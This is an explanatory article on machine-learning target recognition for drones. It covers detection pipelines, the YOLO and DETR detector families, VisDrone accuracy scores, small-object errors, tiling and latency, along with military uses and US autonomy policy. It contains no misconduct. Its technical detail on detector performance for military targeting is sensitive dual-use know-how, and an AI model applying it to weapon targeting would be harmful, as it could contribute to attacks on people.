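# Machine-learning target recognition on drones: accuracy, speed and failure

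## What does target recognition on a drone do?

Target recognition on a drone is software that finds objects in the drone's camera images and labels each one by type, such as person, car or tank. Armed forces call it automatic target recognition (ATR), an older name that also covers radar and other sensors. Civilian engineers mostly call it object detection. The software is much the same. Programs that count cars at a junction, look for a lost hiker or mark armoured vehicles for an artillery unit can all start from the same public model. They differ in their training images and in what happens after they detect an object. *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes ATR as already routine in Ukraine.

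### One image, step by step

The camera delivers a stream of frames, often 30 or more a second, each with millions of pixels. The software usually shrinks each frame first to reduce the amount of arithmetic for the small onboard computer. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, ran public detectors on footage from a European defence project, with the image size set to 640 by 640 pixels throughout. Shrinking loses detail. If a car spans 60 pixels in a frame 3,840 pixels wide, it spans only 10 when the frame is shrunk to 640. The software can instead cut the frame into overlapping tiles and run the detector on each, which keeps the detail but multiplies the computation.

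The prepared image then goes into a neural network, a series of calculations whose settings come from training on example images. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (Ye and Kyrkou, 2026) divides a typical detector for traffic drones into three parts. The backbone turns pixels into feature maps, which are grids recording where patterns such as edges and textures occur. The neck combines maps made at different scales so that the detector can find both a distant car and a nearby bus. The head uses the combined maps to produce boxes, each with a position, a size and a score for every class of object on the detector's list.

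This raw output often contains several overlapping boxes for one car. Many detectors therefore need a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes those that overlap it too much. NMS measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The deletions are usually harmless, but two people standing shoulder to shoulder can be detected as one.

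The software then discards any detection that scores below a confidence threshold. Suppose four boxes survive the clean-up: a car at 0.91, another car at 0.58, a person at 0.34 and a person at 0.12. With the threshold at 0.5, the operator's screen shows two cars and no people. At 0.3 one person also appears, but over a long flight so will many bushes and shadows that score about the same. The network's output is the same at either threshold. Someone sets the threshold, normally before take-off, and the sensible choice depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. A mountain rescue team will accept many false alarms to avoid missing a hiker. An empty screen means only that nothing scored above the threshold. A score of 0.91 doesn't guarantee that the detector is right 91 times in 100. Engineers have to measure how closely the scores match the detector's actual accuracy, which is called calibration.

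A plain image detector processes each frame separately, so the car in one frame and the same car a thirtieth of a second later are two unrelated boxes. A tracker links them by estimating where each object should appear next, matching that estimate to the new boxes and giving each object an ID number. Ye and Kyrkou describe this as the step in traffic monitoring that turns separate detections into trajectories. ByteTrack, a popular tracker, also uses low-scoring boxes to continue existing tracks, which helps when a tree partly hides a car. *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) cites a study of military surveillance from drones in which ByteTrack paired with YOLO11, a small detector, did best of several combinations.

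Tracking steadies the picture on the operator's screen, but it can keep a wrong label attached to a target's ID number for as long as the track lasts. The tracker may also swap the numbers of two similar vehicles that pass close together. Recognizing the same vehicle across several drones, with different angles and light, remains an open problem, according to Ye and Kyrkou.

In the last step, the result goes to the person or system that uses it. For a traffic drone, this may be a city control centre estimating congestion, and for a military drone, it may be an analyst, a pilot or the drone's own steering program.

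### From templates to learned detectors

Early radar operators recognised targets by listening to the returned signal played as sound. Later programs compared the signal, or an image, with stored patterns, and CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* still describes the core of automatic target recognition (ATR) as matching sensor data against known templates or behavioural models. A template of a tank seen from the side works well on other tanks seen from that angle, but the match degrades if the tank is turned, covered with a net or half in shadow.

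Engineers then tried describing objects by hand-designed features. One well-known method counts the directions of the edges in each small patch of the image, and a simple classifier sorts the counts into "car" and "not car". Deep learning removed the need to design features by hand. People draw boxes around objects in thousands of images, and training adjusts the network until its boxes resemble theirs. Ye and Kyrkou report a comparison of four vehicle detectors in which the two deep-learning ones, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, beat both an edge-counting method and one that looks for changes against a fixed background.

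Machine learning moved the manual work into labelling. CSIS found that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence had to bring in volunteers and private companies to label its drone footage, and had to write formal standards so that they all labelled it the same way. Engineers can inspect a template to see what it will match, but they can't do the same with a trained network, because no one wrote down the features it uses to recognise a tank.

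Two-stage networks such as Faster R-CNN are one of three families of learned detector in use. They first propose regions of the image that might contain an object, then classify each region and tighten the box around any object. The earliest versions found these regions by grouping similar pixels (*Attention from Above*, 2026). Later versions also learned to propose the regions.

Single-stage networks skip the proposals and predict boxes and class scores for the whole image in one pass. The best known is YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), which appeared in 2016 and was attractive for its speed. It has gone through many versions since.

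Transformer detectors use an architecture from language processing to relate every part of the image to every other part, so they can use distant context when predicting a box. The original, DETR, predicts all the objects as one set. Its training pairs each real object with exactly one prediction, which discourages duplicates and makes the NMS clean-up unnecessary. DETR also needed a lot of computation and was generally poor at detecting small objects. RT-DETR (real-time DETR) reduced the computation by processing the different image scales more efficiently.

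Researchers disagree somewhat about which family suits a drone. *UFO-DETR* (2026) treats two-stage networks as accurate but too heavy for real-time work in flight, and favours RT-DETR over YOLO for small objects. *Small Object Detection Model with Spatial Laplacian Pyramid Attention* (2026) notes that work on aerial images has leaned towards two-stage networks because they tend to be more accurate, but adds that single-stage networks have narrowed the gap. Both can be right, since a server on the ground has power and time that a drone in flight lacks. Perhaps tellingly, Liezenga and colleagues, who had military use in mind, tested six versions of YOLO and two relatives of DETR but no two-stage networks. The families also overlap, since YOLOv10, like DETR, does not need NMS.

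All three families still have difficulty with objects seen from a height. *TOGBench* (2026), which surveys the three families, notes that an object only a few pixels across carries little information about its appearance and is easily lost in the background. The choice of family matters less to the rest of the chain than one might expect, because all three output the same boxes, labels and scores.

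### What a label leaves out

Suppose a drone passes over a pickup truck on a farm track. Its detector establishes that an object is there (detection) and assigns it a type, here "pickup truck" (classification). The detector's output does not show whether it is one particular truck, such as the one that left a certain depot that morning (identification), or whether anyone may lawfully attack it (judgement).

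Identification fails because different objects can look alike. Two pickups of the same make and colour produce nearly the same pixels, and a detector whose only label is "pickup truck" will label them both that way. Their number plates differ but are too small to read from the air. The route a truck took or a radio message could also distinguish it, but the detector's image contains neither. Other equipment can sometimes fill the gap. A tracker can identify a truck it has followed without a break since the depot, and a map position may be enough to identify a building. The identification is then only as reliable as the tracker or the map.

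Target recognition is even less able to judge whether an attack would be legal. The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, to spare people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. The same pickup may look identical from above whether it is carrying ammunition or a family. Weighing harm against advantage also requires information from outside the box that the software draws around the truck, about the surrounding street and the purpose of the operation.

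The names of a detector's classes can make its output sound like a legal finding. CSIS describes a module from the Ukrainian company ZIR whose software distinguishes, among other things, infantry, civilian automobiles, minivans, trucks and tanks. The label "civilian automobile" means only that the object resembles training images with that label. Soldiers also drive ordinary cars, and a figure in camouflage may be a medic, a hunter or a man trying to surrender.

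The list of labels is growing. YOLO-World, one of the models that Liezenga and colleagues tested, lets the user describe categories in words, and a model that can take "person with raised hands" as a category can pick out something legally relevant. Software can therefore draw more out of a picture, but it still can't supply facts that the picture never contained, such as who owns the truck or what the commander hopes to gain.

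Liezenga and colleagues merged battle tanks, howitzers, cars and vans into a single class, "vehicle", so that they could take models trained on civilian data and test them on military scenes. They note that an operator would have to assess whether a detected vehicle was a threat, and they did not intend the models for operational use.

The word "identify" is used inconsistently in this field, which can mislead readers. CSIS divides ATR into detecting, classifying and tracking, and uses "identifying" for the classifying step. In military optics, "identification" often means naming the exact model, such as a T-72 tank rather than a T-62. This is finer classification, and it doesn't establish which T-72 it is or who is inside. A manufacturer's claim that its drone identifies targets is therefore ambiguous unless the manufacturer specifies which meaning it intends.

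### Who acts on the result

The same boxes and labels can serve three different purposes, but in each case the identification and judgement they lack must come from another source.

In its mildest use, target recognition alerts an operator. In VEZHA, the Ukrainian military's system for streaming drone video, software ranks live feeds by how much is happening in them, so footage of empty fields drops down the queue. CSIS reports that people still do most of the classifying and logging. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting platform, also shows material to people. A false alarm at this stage takes up someone's attention, but that person can look again. A missed object is worse because nobody is prompted to look.

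In the next use, the pilot finds an object on the video feed and confirms it as the target, and the onboard computer then keeps it in view and steers towards it. This is useful when jamming cuts the radio link or the signal lags by two or three seconds, both of which CSIS lists among the difficulties that drone pilots in Ukraine face. The software may not use a class label, since a tracker can follow a patch of image without identifying what is in it. The pilot identifies and judges the target only once, when confirming it. If the link then fails, no one can stop the attack if the tracker switches to another vehicle or a bus pulls up beside the target.

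The last use is choosing a target without an operator. The detector's label and score, compared with a threshold, replace the operator's decision. People still exercise judgement, but they do so in advance, by deciding that the drone may attack anything that scores above that threshold for "tank" in a given area and during given hours. They make that decision before anyone has seen the objects it covers, so it cannot catch the detector's errors.

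US policy makes the same main distinction. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, though its software may cue possible targets to the operator or home in on a chosen one. Alerting and holding therefore both count as semi-autonomous. The autonomous category includes operator-supervised systems, which select and engage targets themselves while a person can intervene to stop them.

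Public debate mostly uses the phrases human "in the loop" and "on the loop" instead. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article, roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the directive's 2012 version, notes that "human in the loop" did not appear in the department's policy.

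Under the directive's 2023 text, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. A weapon that searches for any T-72 is therefore autonomous, however accurate its classifier. Just Security describes a less clear case, in which an operator sends a swarm of drones after a formation and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, so the wording may change.

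The drone itself does not always show which use it belongs to. Anduril's Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target, so Just Security counts it as semi-autonomous in practice. Claims about Russia's V2U attack drone are less clear. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and CSIS says in a single paragraph both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that the V2U is fully autonomous.

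Weapons that choose their own targets are older than learned detectors. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and attack radar transmitters since the early 1990s, according to Just Security. But a radar transmitter can be found by the signal it emits, while a drone with a camera has to recognize a truck on a farm track by its appearance alone.

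## How accurate are detectors on images taken from drones?

On VisDrone, the benchmark most researchers use for drone images, the record mean average precision (mAP) in August 2026 was 48 out of 100. Detectors small enough to run easily in flight score about 20. mAP combines several simpler measures, so a score of 48 does not mean that a detector found 48% of the objects.

### How the scoring works

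People first draw a box around every object in a set of test images. A detection counts as correct if it has the right label and its box overlaps one of the drawn boxes enough. The measure of overlap is again intersection over union (IoU), which is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch. The usual minimum is 0.5, which is the IoU of a box that is the right size but sits a third of its width to one side. Each drawn box can match only one detection, so a second box on the same car counts as an error.

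Precision is the share of reported detections that are correct. Recall is the share of the objects present that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, so either number is of little use without the other. For example, a detector that correctly reports one bus and misses every other object has perfect precision.

Average precision (AP) measures a detector's accuracy on one class across all confidence thresholds. Suppose an image contains four cars and the detector reports five. When its detections are ranked from highest to lowest confidence, the first, second and fourth are correct and the third and fifth are wrong.

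| Rank | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | No | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | No | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Recall rises by a quarter at the first, second and fourth detections. AP is the sum of these rises, each multiplied by the precision at that point: 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. The fourth car adds nothing because the detector never finds it. mAP is the average of AP over all the classes. Papers usually multiply it by 100, and many call it "AP".

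mAP has two common versions. For mAP at IoU 0.5, a loosely placed box is good enough. For mAP at 0.5 to 0.95, researchers repeat the calculation with ten minimum IoUs (0.50, 0.55 and so on up to 0.95) and average the results. The second version rewards tight boxes, so placement errors lower the score more, especially for small objects. If a box 100 pixels square is one pixel too far right and one too far down, its IoU is 0.96 and it passes all ten minimums. A box 10 pixels square with the same error has an IoU of 0.68 and passes four. That error doesn't matter to a rescue team that only wants to know whether a hiker is there, so the looser version suits it better. The scores below are for 0.5 to 0.95 unless otherwise stated.

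### Scores on VisDrone

A team at Tianjin University collected VisDrone's images with drones over 14 Chinese cities. The benchmark has 6,471 training images, 548 validation images and 1,610 public test images. Its ten classes are pedestrian, people (those not standing or walking), bicycle, car, van, truck, tricycle, awning-tricycle, bus and motor (motorcycles). The scenes are crowded, with an average of 71 objects per validation image according to *Edge-Constrained UAV Small-Object Detection* (Lei, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

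The smallest detectors in regular use have two or three million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Farooqui, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head*, compared nine of them on images shrunk to 640 by 640 pixels. Their own modified YOLOv10 scored highest, at 20.7, or 35.1 at IoU 0.5. Detectors about ten times larger do better on images of similar size. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LiG-DETR*, measured 29.4 for both YOLO26-L and the transformer RF-DETR-L, and 37.1 for their own design, which magnifies parts of the image. The record is 48.4, or 74.3 at IoU 0.5, which Islam (2026), in *Variable-Granularity Tokenization for High-Resolution Object Detection*, reports for a transformer detector with 365 million parameters and an input of 2,048 by 1,152 pixels. Islam gives the best earlier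 result as 42.3.

Part of that lead comes from the input size. In *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?*, Becker, Bayer and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model, YOLOv10s, at several resolutions. Its score rose from 22.9 at 640 pixels to 33.7 at 1,280 and 38.5 at 2,048. At a high enough resolution, a small model scores higher than much larger models running at 640 pixels.

| Detector | Input, longer side (pixels) | VisDrone validation score | Measured by |
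|---|---|---|---|
| LAF-YOLOv10 | 640 | 20.7 | Farooqui and colleagues |
| YOLOv10s | 640 | 22.9 | Becker and colleagues |
| YOLO26-L | 640 | 29.4 | Zhang and colleagues |
| LiG-DETR | 704, plus magnified parts | 37.1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| YOLOv10s | 2,048 | 38.5 | Becker and colleagues |
| YOLO26m | 2,048 | 41.3 | Becker and colleagues |
| Co-DETR with EVA-02 backbone | 2,048 | 48.4 | Islam |

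These are all validation scores, which papers usually quote, and they overstate the detectors' accuracy. On the public test images, Islam's record-holding detector drops from 48.4 to 37.6, and YOLOv10s at 2,048 pixels drops from 38.5 to 33.5. Becker and colleagues found that the test images have twice the share of objects under 8 pixels that the validation images have, which probably explains much of the drop. So a different selection of drone photographs, from the same benchmark and the same kind of city, can lower a detector's score by about ten points.

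Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because training recipes and scoring rules differ. Farooqui and colleagues report a score of 19.0 for the public model YOLOv8n on the validation images at 640 pixels, while Lei and colleagues report 15.1 for it on the same images at the same size. Lei and colleagues count at most 100 detections per image, where VisDrone's official software allows 500, and Islam notes that the lower cap understates the score. A lead of two or three points over a score copied from another paper is therefore weak evidence of a better detector.

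The same models do much better on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs taken mostly from ground level. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) lists YOLOv10s at 46.3 on COCO, about double its VisDrone score at the same 640-pixel input. YOLO26m scores 53.1 on COCO but only 41.3 on VisDrone, even at 2,048 pixels. Researchers trained the models on images from each benchmark before testing them on it, so unfamiliarity with drone images does not explain the gap.

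Without that training, the results are far worse. *Light-Weight Cross-Modal Enhancement Method* (Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested YOLO-World, the detector that takes its categories as text, on VisDrone test images. The largest version scored 8.6 when trained only on ordinary photographs. Training it on drone images from other collections raised the score to 12.2.

VisDrone differs from COCO mainly in the size of its objects. Both benchmarks call an object small if its box covers less than 32 by 32 pixels and large if it covers more than 96 by 96. On VisDrone, RF-DETR-L scores 65.1 on large objects and 18.6 on small ones. The large-object score is not far below the 68.9 that YOLO26m gets on large objects in COCO. A bus that fills much of the frame is about as easy to detect from a drone as from the pavement, but by Lei and colleagues' count, fewer than 3% of VisDrone's validation objects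 are large and 69% are small. Nearly a third cover less than 16 by 16 pixels.

### Why small objects cause most of the errors

The number of pixels on an object follows from the camera and the height. For a camera pointing straight down:

ground size of a pixel = altitude × pixel pitch ÷ focal length

Pixel pitch is the width of one light-sensing cell on the camera chip. A civilian camera drone with a one-inch sensor might have a pitch of 2.4 µm and a lens with a focal length of 8.8 mm. At 100 m, each pixel then covers 100 × 0.0000024 ÷ 0.0088 = 0.027 m (2.7 cm) of ground. A person 0.5 m wide spans about 18 pixels, enough for someone viewing the full photograph to make out a figure. But the photograph is 5,472 pixels wide, and shrinking it to 640 pixels divides every length in the image by 8.55. This reduces the person to about 2 pixels wide and a 4.5 m long car from 165 pixels to 19.

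Becker and colleagues measured how recall depends on an object's size in the image that enters the network, taking size as the square root of the box's area. Recall reached 25% at 5.6 pixels, 50% at 8.7 and 75% at 14.3. The 2-pixel person is well below that range. If we treat the person as half a metre square, the drone would have to descend to about 25 m to have an even chance of detecting them with an input 640 pixels wide, or stay at 100 m and use an input about 2,600 pixels wide. These figures are rough because the recall curve comes from one small model and one benchmark, but they show how much recall is lost by shrinking the image.

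The network then reduces the detail further. In a standard YOLO, each cell of the finest feature map covers 8 by 8 pixels of the image, and each cell of the two coarser maps covers 16 by 16 or 32 by 32. An object of 16 by 16 pixels therefore fills four cells of the finest map and a quarter of a cell in the coarsest, which preserves little of its shape.

Farooqui and colleagues estimated how many points the score at IoU 0.5 would gain if each kind of error were eliminated. The smallest standard YOLOv10, which scored 31.8, would gain 12.3 points without missed objects, 8.1 without false alarms on background, 5.2 without badly placed boxes and 3.8 without wrong classes. Its errors mostly come from failing to separate objects from their surroundings, and less often from misclassifying them. In one highway scene, the same model found all 18 vehicles but also reported four lane markings as objects.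 At a busy intersection, it found 15 of 23 pedestrians.

Detectors miss a larger share of objects when scenes are denser and models are smaller. Lei and colleagues ran YOLOX-Nano, a detector with under a million parameters, on the 139 validation images with the most small objects. It found 2,478 objects and missed 11,200.

Low resolution only partly explains why detectors miss small objects. When Becker and colleagues blurred large objects to half their resolution, recall fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. Small objects enlarged to the same apparent size, with the same loss of detail, had a recall of 0.71. With a fourfold change, recall was 0.67 for the blurred large objects and 0.42 for the enlarged small ones. Objects that look small in VisDrone also tend to be in crowds or behind other things, so a better camera would help detectors find only some of them.

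### Larger inputs, tiles and finer layers

Shrinking the image less can improve accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the width and height of RF-DETR-L's input, its score rose from 29.4 to 37.4, slightly higher than their own design's. But the larger input required almost seven times as much arithmetic per image, which matters on a drone's small computer.

Higher-resolution input still seems to be a better use of computing power than most changes to the network. *Small Object Detection Model with Spatial Laplacian Pyramid Attention* proposes a redesigned backbone, but it reports that raising another detector's input from 600 × 1,000 to 1,200 × 1,999 pixels added 4.7 points, far more than the redesign added at the lower resolution. In a direct comparison by Becker and colleagues, the small YOLOv10s at 2,048 pixels beat the medium YOLOv10m at 1,280 by 1.7 points with almost the same amount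 of computation.

Memory limits input size, so the software usually splits a large image into overlapping tiles and runs the detector on each one. It then converts the resulting boxes back to positions in the whole image and merges the duplicates. With tiling, the person from the example keeps all 18 pixels, but covering a photograph of 5,472 by 3,648 pixels with 640-pixel tiles that overlap by 30% takes 96 runs of the detector instead of one.

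Tiling also causes errors where tiles meet. If a lorry lies across the edge of one tile and wholly inside the next, the detector draws one box around part of the lorry and another around all of it. Becker and colleagues illustrate a case where the two boxes have an IoU of 0.41, too low for the clean-up step to treat them as duplicates, so the lorry is counted twice. Overlapping the tiles ensures that at least one contains the whole of a small object, but doesn't guarantee this for an object larger than the overlap. Many systems therefore also run the detector on a shrunken copy of the whole frame.

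Tiling's strong reputation rests partly on weak comparisons. Papers often compare it with a single run at low resolution, which mixes the benefit of tiles with the benefit of extra pixels. Becker and colleagues separated the two by testing YOLOv10s on VisDrone. The popular tiling tool SAHI scored 31.5, while a single run at 1,280 pixels scored 33.7. Adding tiles to that single run raised the score to 35.0, but training and running the model at 2,048 pixels instead gave 38.5 in about a fifth of the time.

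The result reversed on DOTA, a benchmark of aerial and satellite images several thousand pixels wide, where training at full resolution exceeded the graphics card's memory. A single run at 2,048 pixels scored 65.5 at IoU 0.5, and adding tiles raised the score to 68.5. A new merging method, which combines the detector's raw outputs before deciding on any boxes, raised it to 71.0. A typical VisDrone image is only about 1,360 pixels wide, so the 5,472-pixel photograph is closer in size to DOTA's images. Tiling is therefore probably worthwhile for high-resolution stills when the results aren't needed immediately.

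Newer designs use the extra resolution only where it seems useful. Zhang and colleagues select the parts of the image with the most fine detail, magnify them and run detection once on the result, which avoids the seams. With the smallest selection, their method scored 34.6, five points above the plain detector, and used a third of the computation that doubling the input required. Islam's method instead lowers the resolution of regions that look empty or contain only straight lines, such as road markings. It discarded a fifth of the image patches and lost 0.15 points.

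Such methods select areas for detailed processing before the detector runs, so the detector is more likely to miss objects elsewhere. With 30% of the patches removed, it missed 13% of the objects centred in patches that Islam's straight-line test had left coarse, compared with 0.5% of those in fine patches.

Another remedy, which takes less computation, is to change the network instead of the image. Designers add a detection layer, usually called P2, that works on a feature map with one cell for every 4 by 4 pixels, so an object of 16 by 16 pixels covers 16 cells instead of four. Farooqui and colleagues added this layer to the smallest YOLOv10 and removed the one for very large objects, which are rare from the air. The score at IoU 0.5 rose from 31.8 to 33.1. They expect the benefit mainly for objects of 6 to 16 pixels, because a 4-pixel object contains almost no texture to recognise. Lei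 and colleagues report that P2 improved YOLOX-Nano's small-object score by 31%, but only from 2.95 to 3.87 out of 100. Adding the layer required 64% more arithmetic and 76% more memory.

*Reviving the Discarded High-Resolution Feature for Transformer-Based Tiny Object Detection* (2026) applies a similar idea to a much stronger detector, Dome-DETR-L, and reports a rise from 39.0 to 40.6.

These gains are modest because a finer layer can only use detail that reached the network. It cannot recover a hiker who was reduced to 2 pixels when the image was shrunk. Zhang and colleagues found that RF-DETR-L gained one point when they built a finer feature map from the same shrunken image, but six when they added features from magnified pieces of the original.

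### The limits of mAP

A detector in use runs at one confidence threshold, but mAP averages over all of them. In the example with four cars, a threshold just below the second detection finds two cars with no false alarms. A threshold just below the fifth finds three cars with two false alarms. The AP is 0.69 in both cases, so a buyer who knows only the mAP cannot tell which of these results the drone will give.

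A detector's mAP does not measure the share of objects it misses. Farooqui and colleagues write that a score of 31.8 leaves roughly two in three objects undetected. That matches their detector's recall of 31.7%, but mAP and recall can differ. In Lei and colleagues' tests, YOLOX-Nano had an mAP of 12.6 at IoU 0.5 and a recall of 29%.

The detector with the best mAP may not be the right one to choose. Of the three variants that Lei and colleagues compared most closely, the one with the lowest mAP (5.3, against 6.8 for the best) had the highest recall, by about a point. It produced a third more false alarms than the best variant in the densest images, but a mountain rescue team might still prefer it because it misses fewer targets.

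The largest gap between benchmark results and real flights is in false alarms. A pilot wants to know how many to expect per hour or per square kilometre, but mAP doesn't measure either rate. A detector that raises one false alarm per 100 images would raise five or six over VisDrone's 548 validation images. These contain almost 39,000 real objects, so the false alarms would barely affect the score. On video at 30 frames a second, the same detector would raise 1,080 false alarms an hour, though a tracker would merge many of them. In a survey using still photographs from 100 m, where about 67 images cover a square kilometre, it would raise about two false alarms per three square kilometres.

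Whether that is tolerable depends on how rare the target is. VisDrone is a poor guide to this because its images are full of objects, while on most searches drones fly over nearly empty ground.

The score also treats all confusions between classes alike. If a detector labels a car as a van, the scoring software records a missed car and a false van, just as it would if the two errors were unrelated. This mistake is harmless in a traffic count, but labelling an ambulance as a truck may not be, and the score penalises both equally. Farooqui and colleagues' best model scores 75.9 on cars and 43.5 on vans at IoU 0.5. The resemblance between cars and vans probably accounts for some of the difference, but confirming this requires a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true class receives each label, which papers on drone detection often leave out.

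Averaging over classes hides weak ones. The 35.1 that Farooqui and colleagues report at IoU 0.5 is the mean of ten scores, which range from 75.9 for cars down to 16.1 for awning-tricycles and 12.7 for bicycles. The mean is therefore no use to someone who needs to find cyclists. Each class also counts equally, however few examples it has, so a handful of objects can change the average a lot. Islam gives an extreme case from AI-TOD-v2, a benchmark of very small objects in aerial images. The benchmark's score for the tiniest objects averages eight classes, and four of them together have only 105 of the 48,995 boxes, so half the score depends on about 0.2% of the objects.

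DOTA's official scoring leaves out every object that its annotators marked as difficult. Becker and colleagues note that this includes everything smaller than 8 pixels.

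## What does working in real time cost in accuracy?

A drone's software has to report an object before the object or the drone has moved too far for the report to be useful. Engineers meet that limit by using smaller networks, smaller images and lower-precision arithmetic. These usually reduce accuracy, and the loss tends to be largest for small objects. Delay also reduces accuracy, because a box that fitted a car when the camera took the picture may no longer fit it when the result arrives.

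### From light to result

Latency is the time from light reaching the camera to a usable result. It begins with the exposure, typically a few milliseconds (ms) in daylight. Reading the image off the sensor often takes another 10 ms or more. Many cameras then compress the image and send it to the onboard computer, which decompresses it. The computer shrinks the image (preprocessing), runs the network (inference), filters the resulting boxes and matches them to existing tracks. Sending the video or the result to the ground by radio adds more delay.

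Published speeds often cover inference alone. *FlyPose* (2026) describes test flights of a system that detects people and estimates their poses. Detection took 13 ms and preprocessing 0.5 ms on a Jetson AGX Orin, a powerful Nvidia onboard computer. But frames reached the computer about 300 ms after the events they showed. The paper also calls this a one-time delay at the start of the video stream, so it is unclear how much lasted through the flight. *Real-time Object and Event Detection Service through Computer Vision and Edge Computing* (2025) timed a different system by pointing its camera at a monitor that changed colour. The camera's image acquisition was the main bottleneck there too.

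LAF-YOLOv10, the modified small detector from Farooqui and colleagues, takes 41 ms to run inference on a Jetson Orin Nano, a smaller board. A drone flying at 15 m/s moves about 0.6 m in that time. If the whole chain takes 200 ms, the drone moves 3 m. The software can largely correct for this movement because the drone measures its speed and heading, but the object's movement is harder to correct for. If the drone hovers above a 4.5 m long car travelling at 15 m/s, the IoU between the detector's box and the car's new position is 0.76 after 41 ms. After 200 ms it is 0.2, too low to count as a correct detection.

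Slow objects have the same problem if they are small. A person half a metre wide who walks at 1.5 m/s moves 0.3 m in 200 ms, which lowers the IoU to 0.25. The error is harmless to a rescue team walking towards a hiker, but it matters more when a tracker has to tell people in a crowd apart.

### Frames per second and delay

A computer can decode one frame while it runs the network on the previous frame and tracks objects in the one before that. The time between results is then shorter than the time each frame takes to process. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) measured this in a fruit-counting system on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a faster version of the Orin Nano. The system processed 45 to 54 frames a second, so a new result appeared about every 20 ms, but each frame took 122 to 158 ms to go from the decoder to the final count.

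The network took about 6 ms when timed separately. In the running system, detection, tracking and counting together took 32 to 39 ms per frame, so most of the delay probably came from decoding and from frames waiting between stages. The researchers ran the system at full speed, which may have lengthened the waits. A second computer that handled every other frame would double the frame rate without shortening the delay for any frame.

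Average processing times can also hide occasional slow frames. Suppose 99 frames in 100 take 40 ms and the other takes 400 ms. The mean is only 44 ms, but at 30 frames a second a slow frame occurs about every three seconds. A drone at 15 m/s flies 6 m before that frame's result arrives, and until then the tracker has to estimate where everything has moved. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) therefore measures the slowest response times as well as jitter, the difference between the slowest and fastest response.

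Frames also tend to take longer to process when a scene is crowded, because there are more boxes to filter and match. In the fruit tests, the average tracking time varied from 15 to 19 ms between videos. Some detectors compensate for delay by predicting where objects will be one frame later. *DaDe* (2022) notes that such a system can collapse when processing overruns, because it can only predict the next frame.

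### Scoring a detector against the present

Ordinary benchmarks compare a detector's boxes with the image it received, however long it took. In *Towards Streaming Perception*, Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020) proposed streaming accuracy, which compares the detector's most recent finished output with the objects' current positions at each moment. If a detector needs 700 ms to process an image, the scoring software keeps using its old boxes until the new ones are ready.

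The tests used street video from cars, at 30 frames a second and 1,920 pixels wide, and ran on a desktop graphics card. The most accurate detector, HTC, had a mean average precision (mAP) of 38.0 in the ordinary test and 6.2 in the streaming test.

| Detector | Image width (pixels) | Time per frame (ms) | Streaming score | Score on small objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTC | 1,920 | 700 | 6.2 | 0.9 |
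| Mask R-CNN | 960 | 57 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
| RetinaNet | 384 | 31 | 6.0 | 0.0 |

RetinaNet was the only one of the three models to finish each frame before the next arrived, but this required shrinking the images so much that it scored no better than HTC. Mask R-CNN scored highest, although it could not process every frame. Its score rose to 13.0 when the software sometimes waited for a new frame instead of starting on one that would soon be out of date.

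Forecasting each object's position helped more, raising the score to 16.7. The software estimated the object's velocity and moved its box accordingly, which took under 2 ms. Because forecasting made up for some of the delay, the best choice became a slower setting, Mask R-CNN at 1,440 pixels, which took 93 ms and scored 17.8. Even with unlimited simulated graphics cards, the best score was 20.3.

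Newer detectors have narrowed this gap. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) found that the streaming and ordinary scores differed little when a detector kept up with the camera. Streaming accuracy is calculated as if the software received each frame the instant the camera took it, so a 300 ms delay in the camera would not lower the score.

Very large drone images take seconds to process. For *Understanding Dynamic Scenes at Gigapixel Scale*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) flew a 122-megapixel camera at 50 to 355 m and took a frame every two seconds. Their software cut each frame into 432 overlapping tiles, over 90% of which were empty. Widening the overlap from 0 to 150 pixels raised the detectors' average mAP from 16.6 to 21.3, but also raised their average inference time from 3.3 to 5.9 seconds. Loading, cutting and merging took another 3.4 seconds, which by itself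 is longer than the two seconds between frames.

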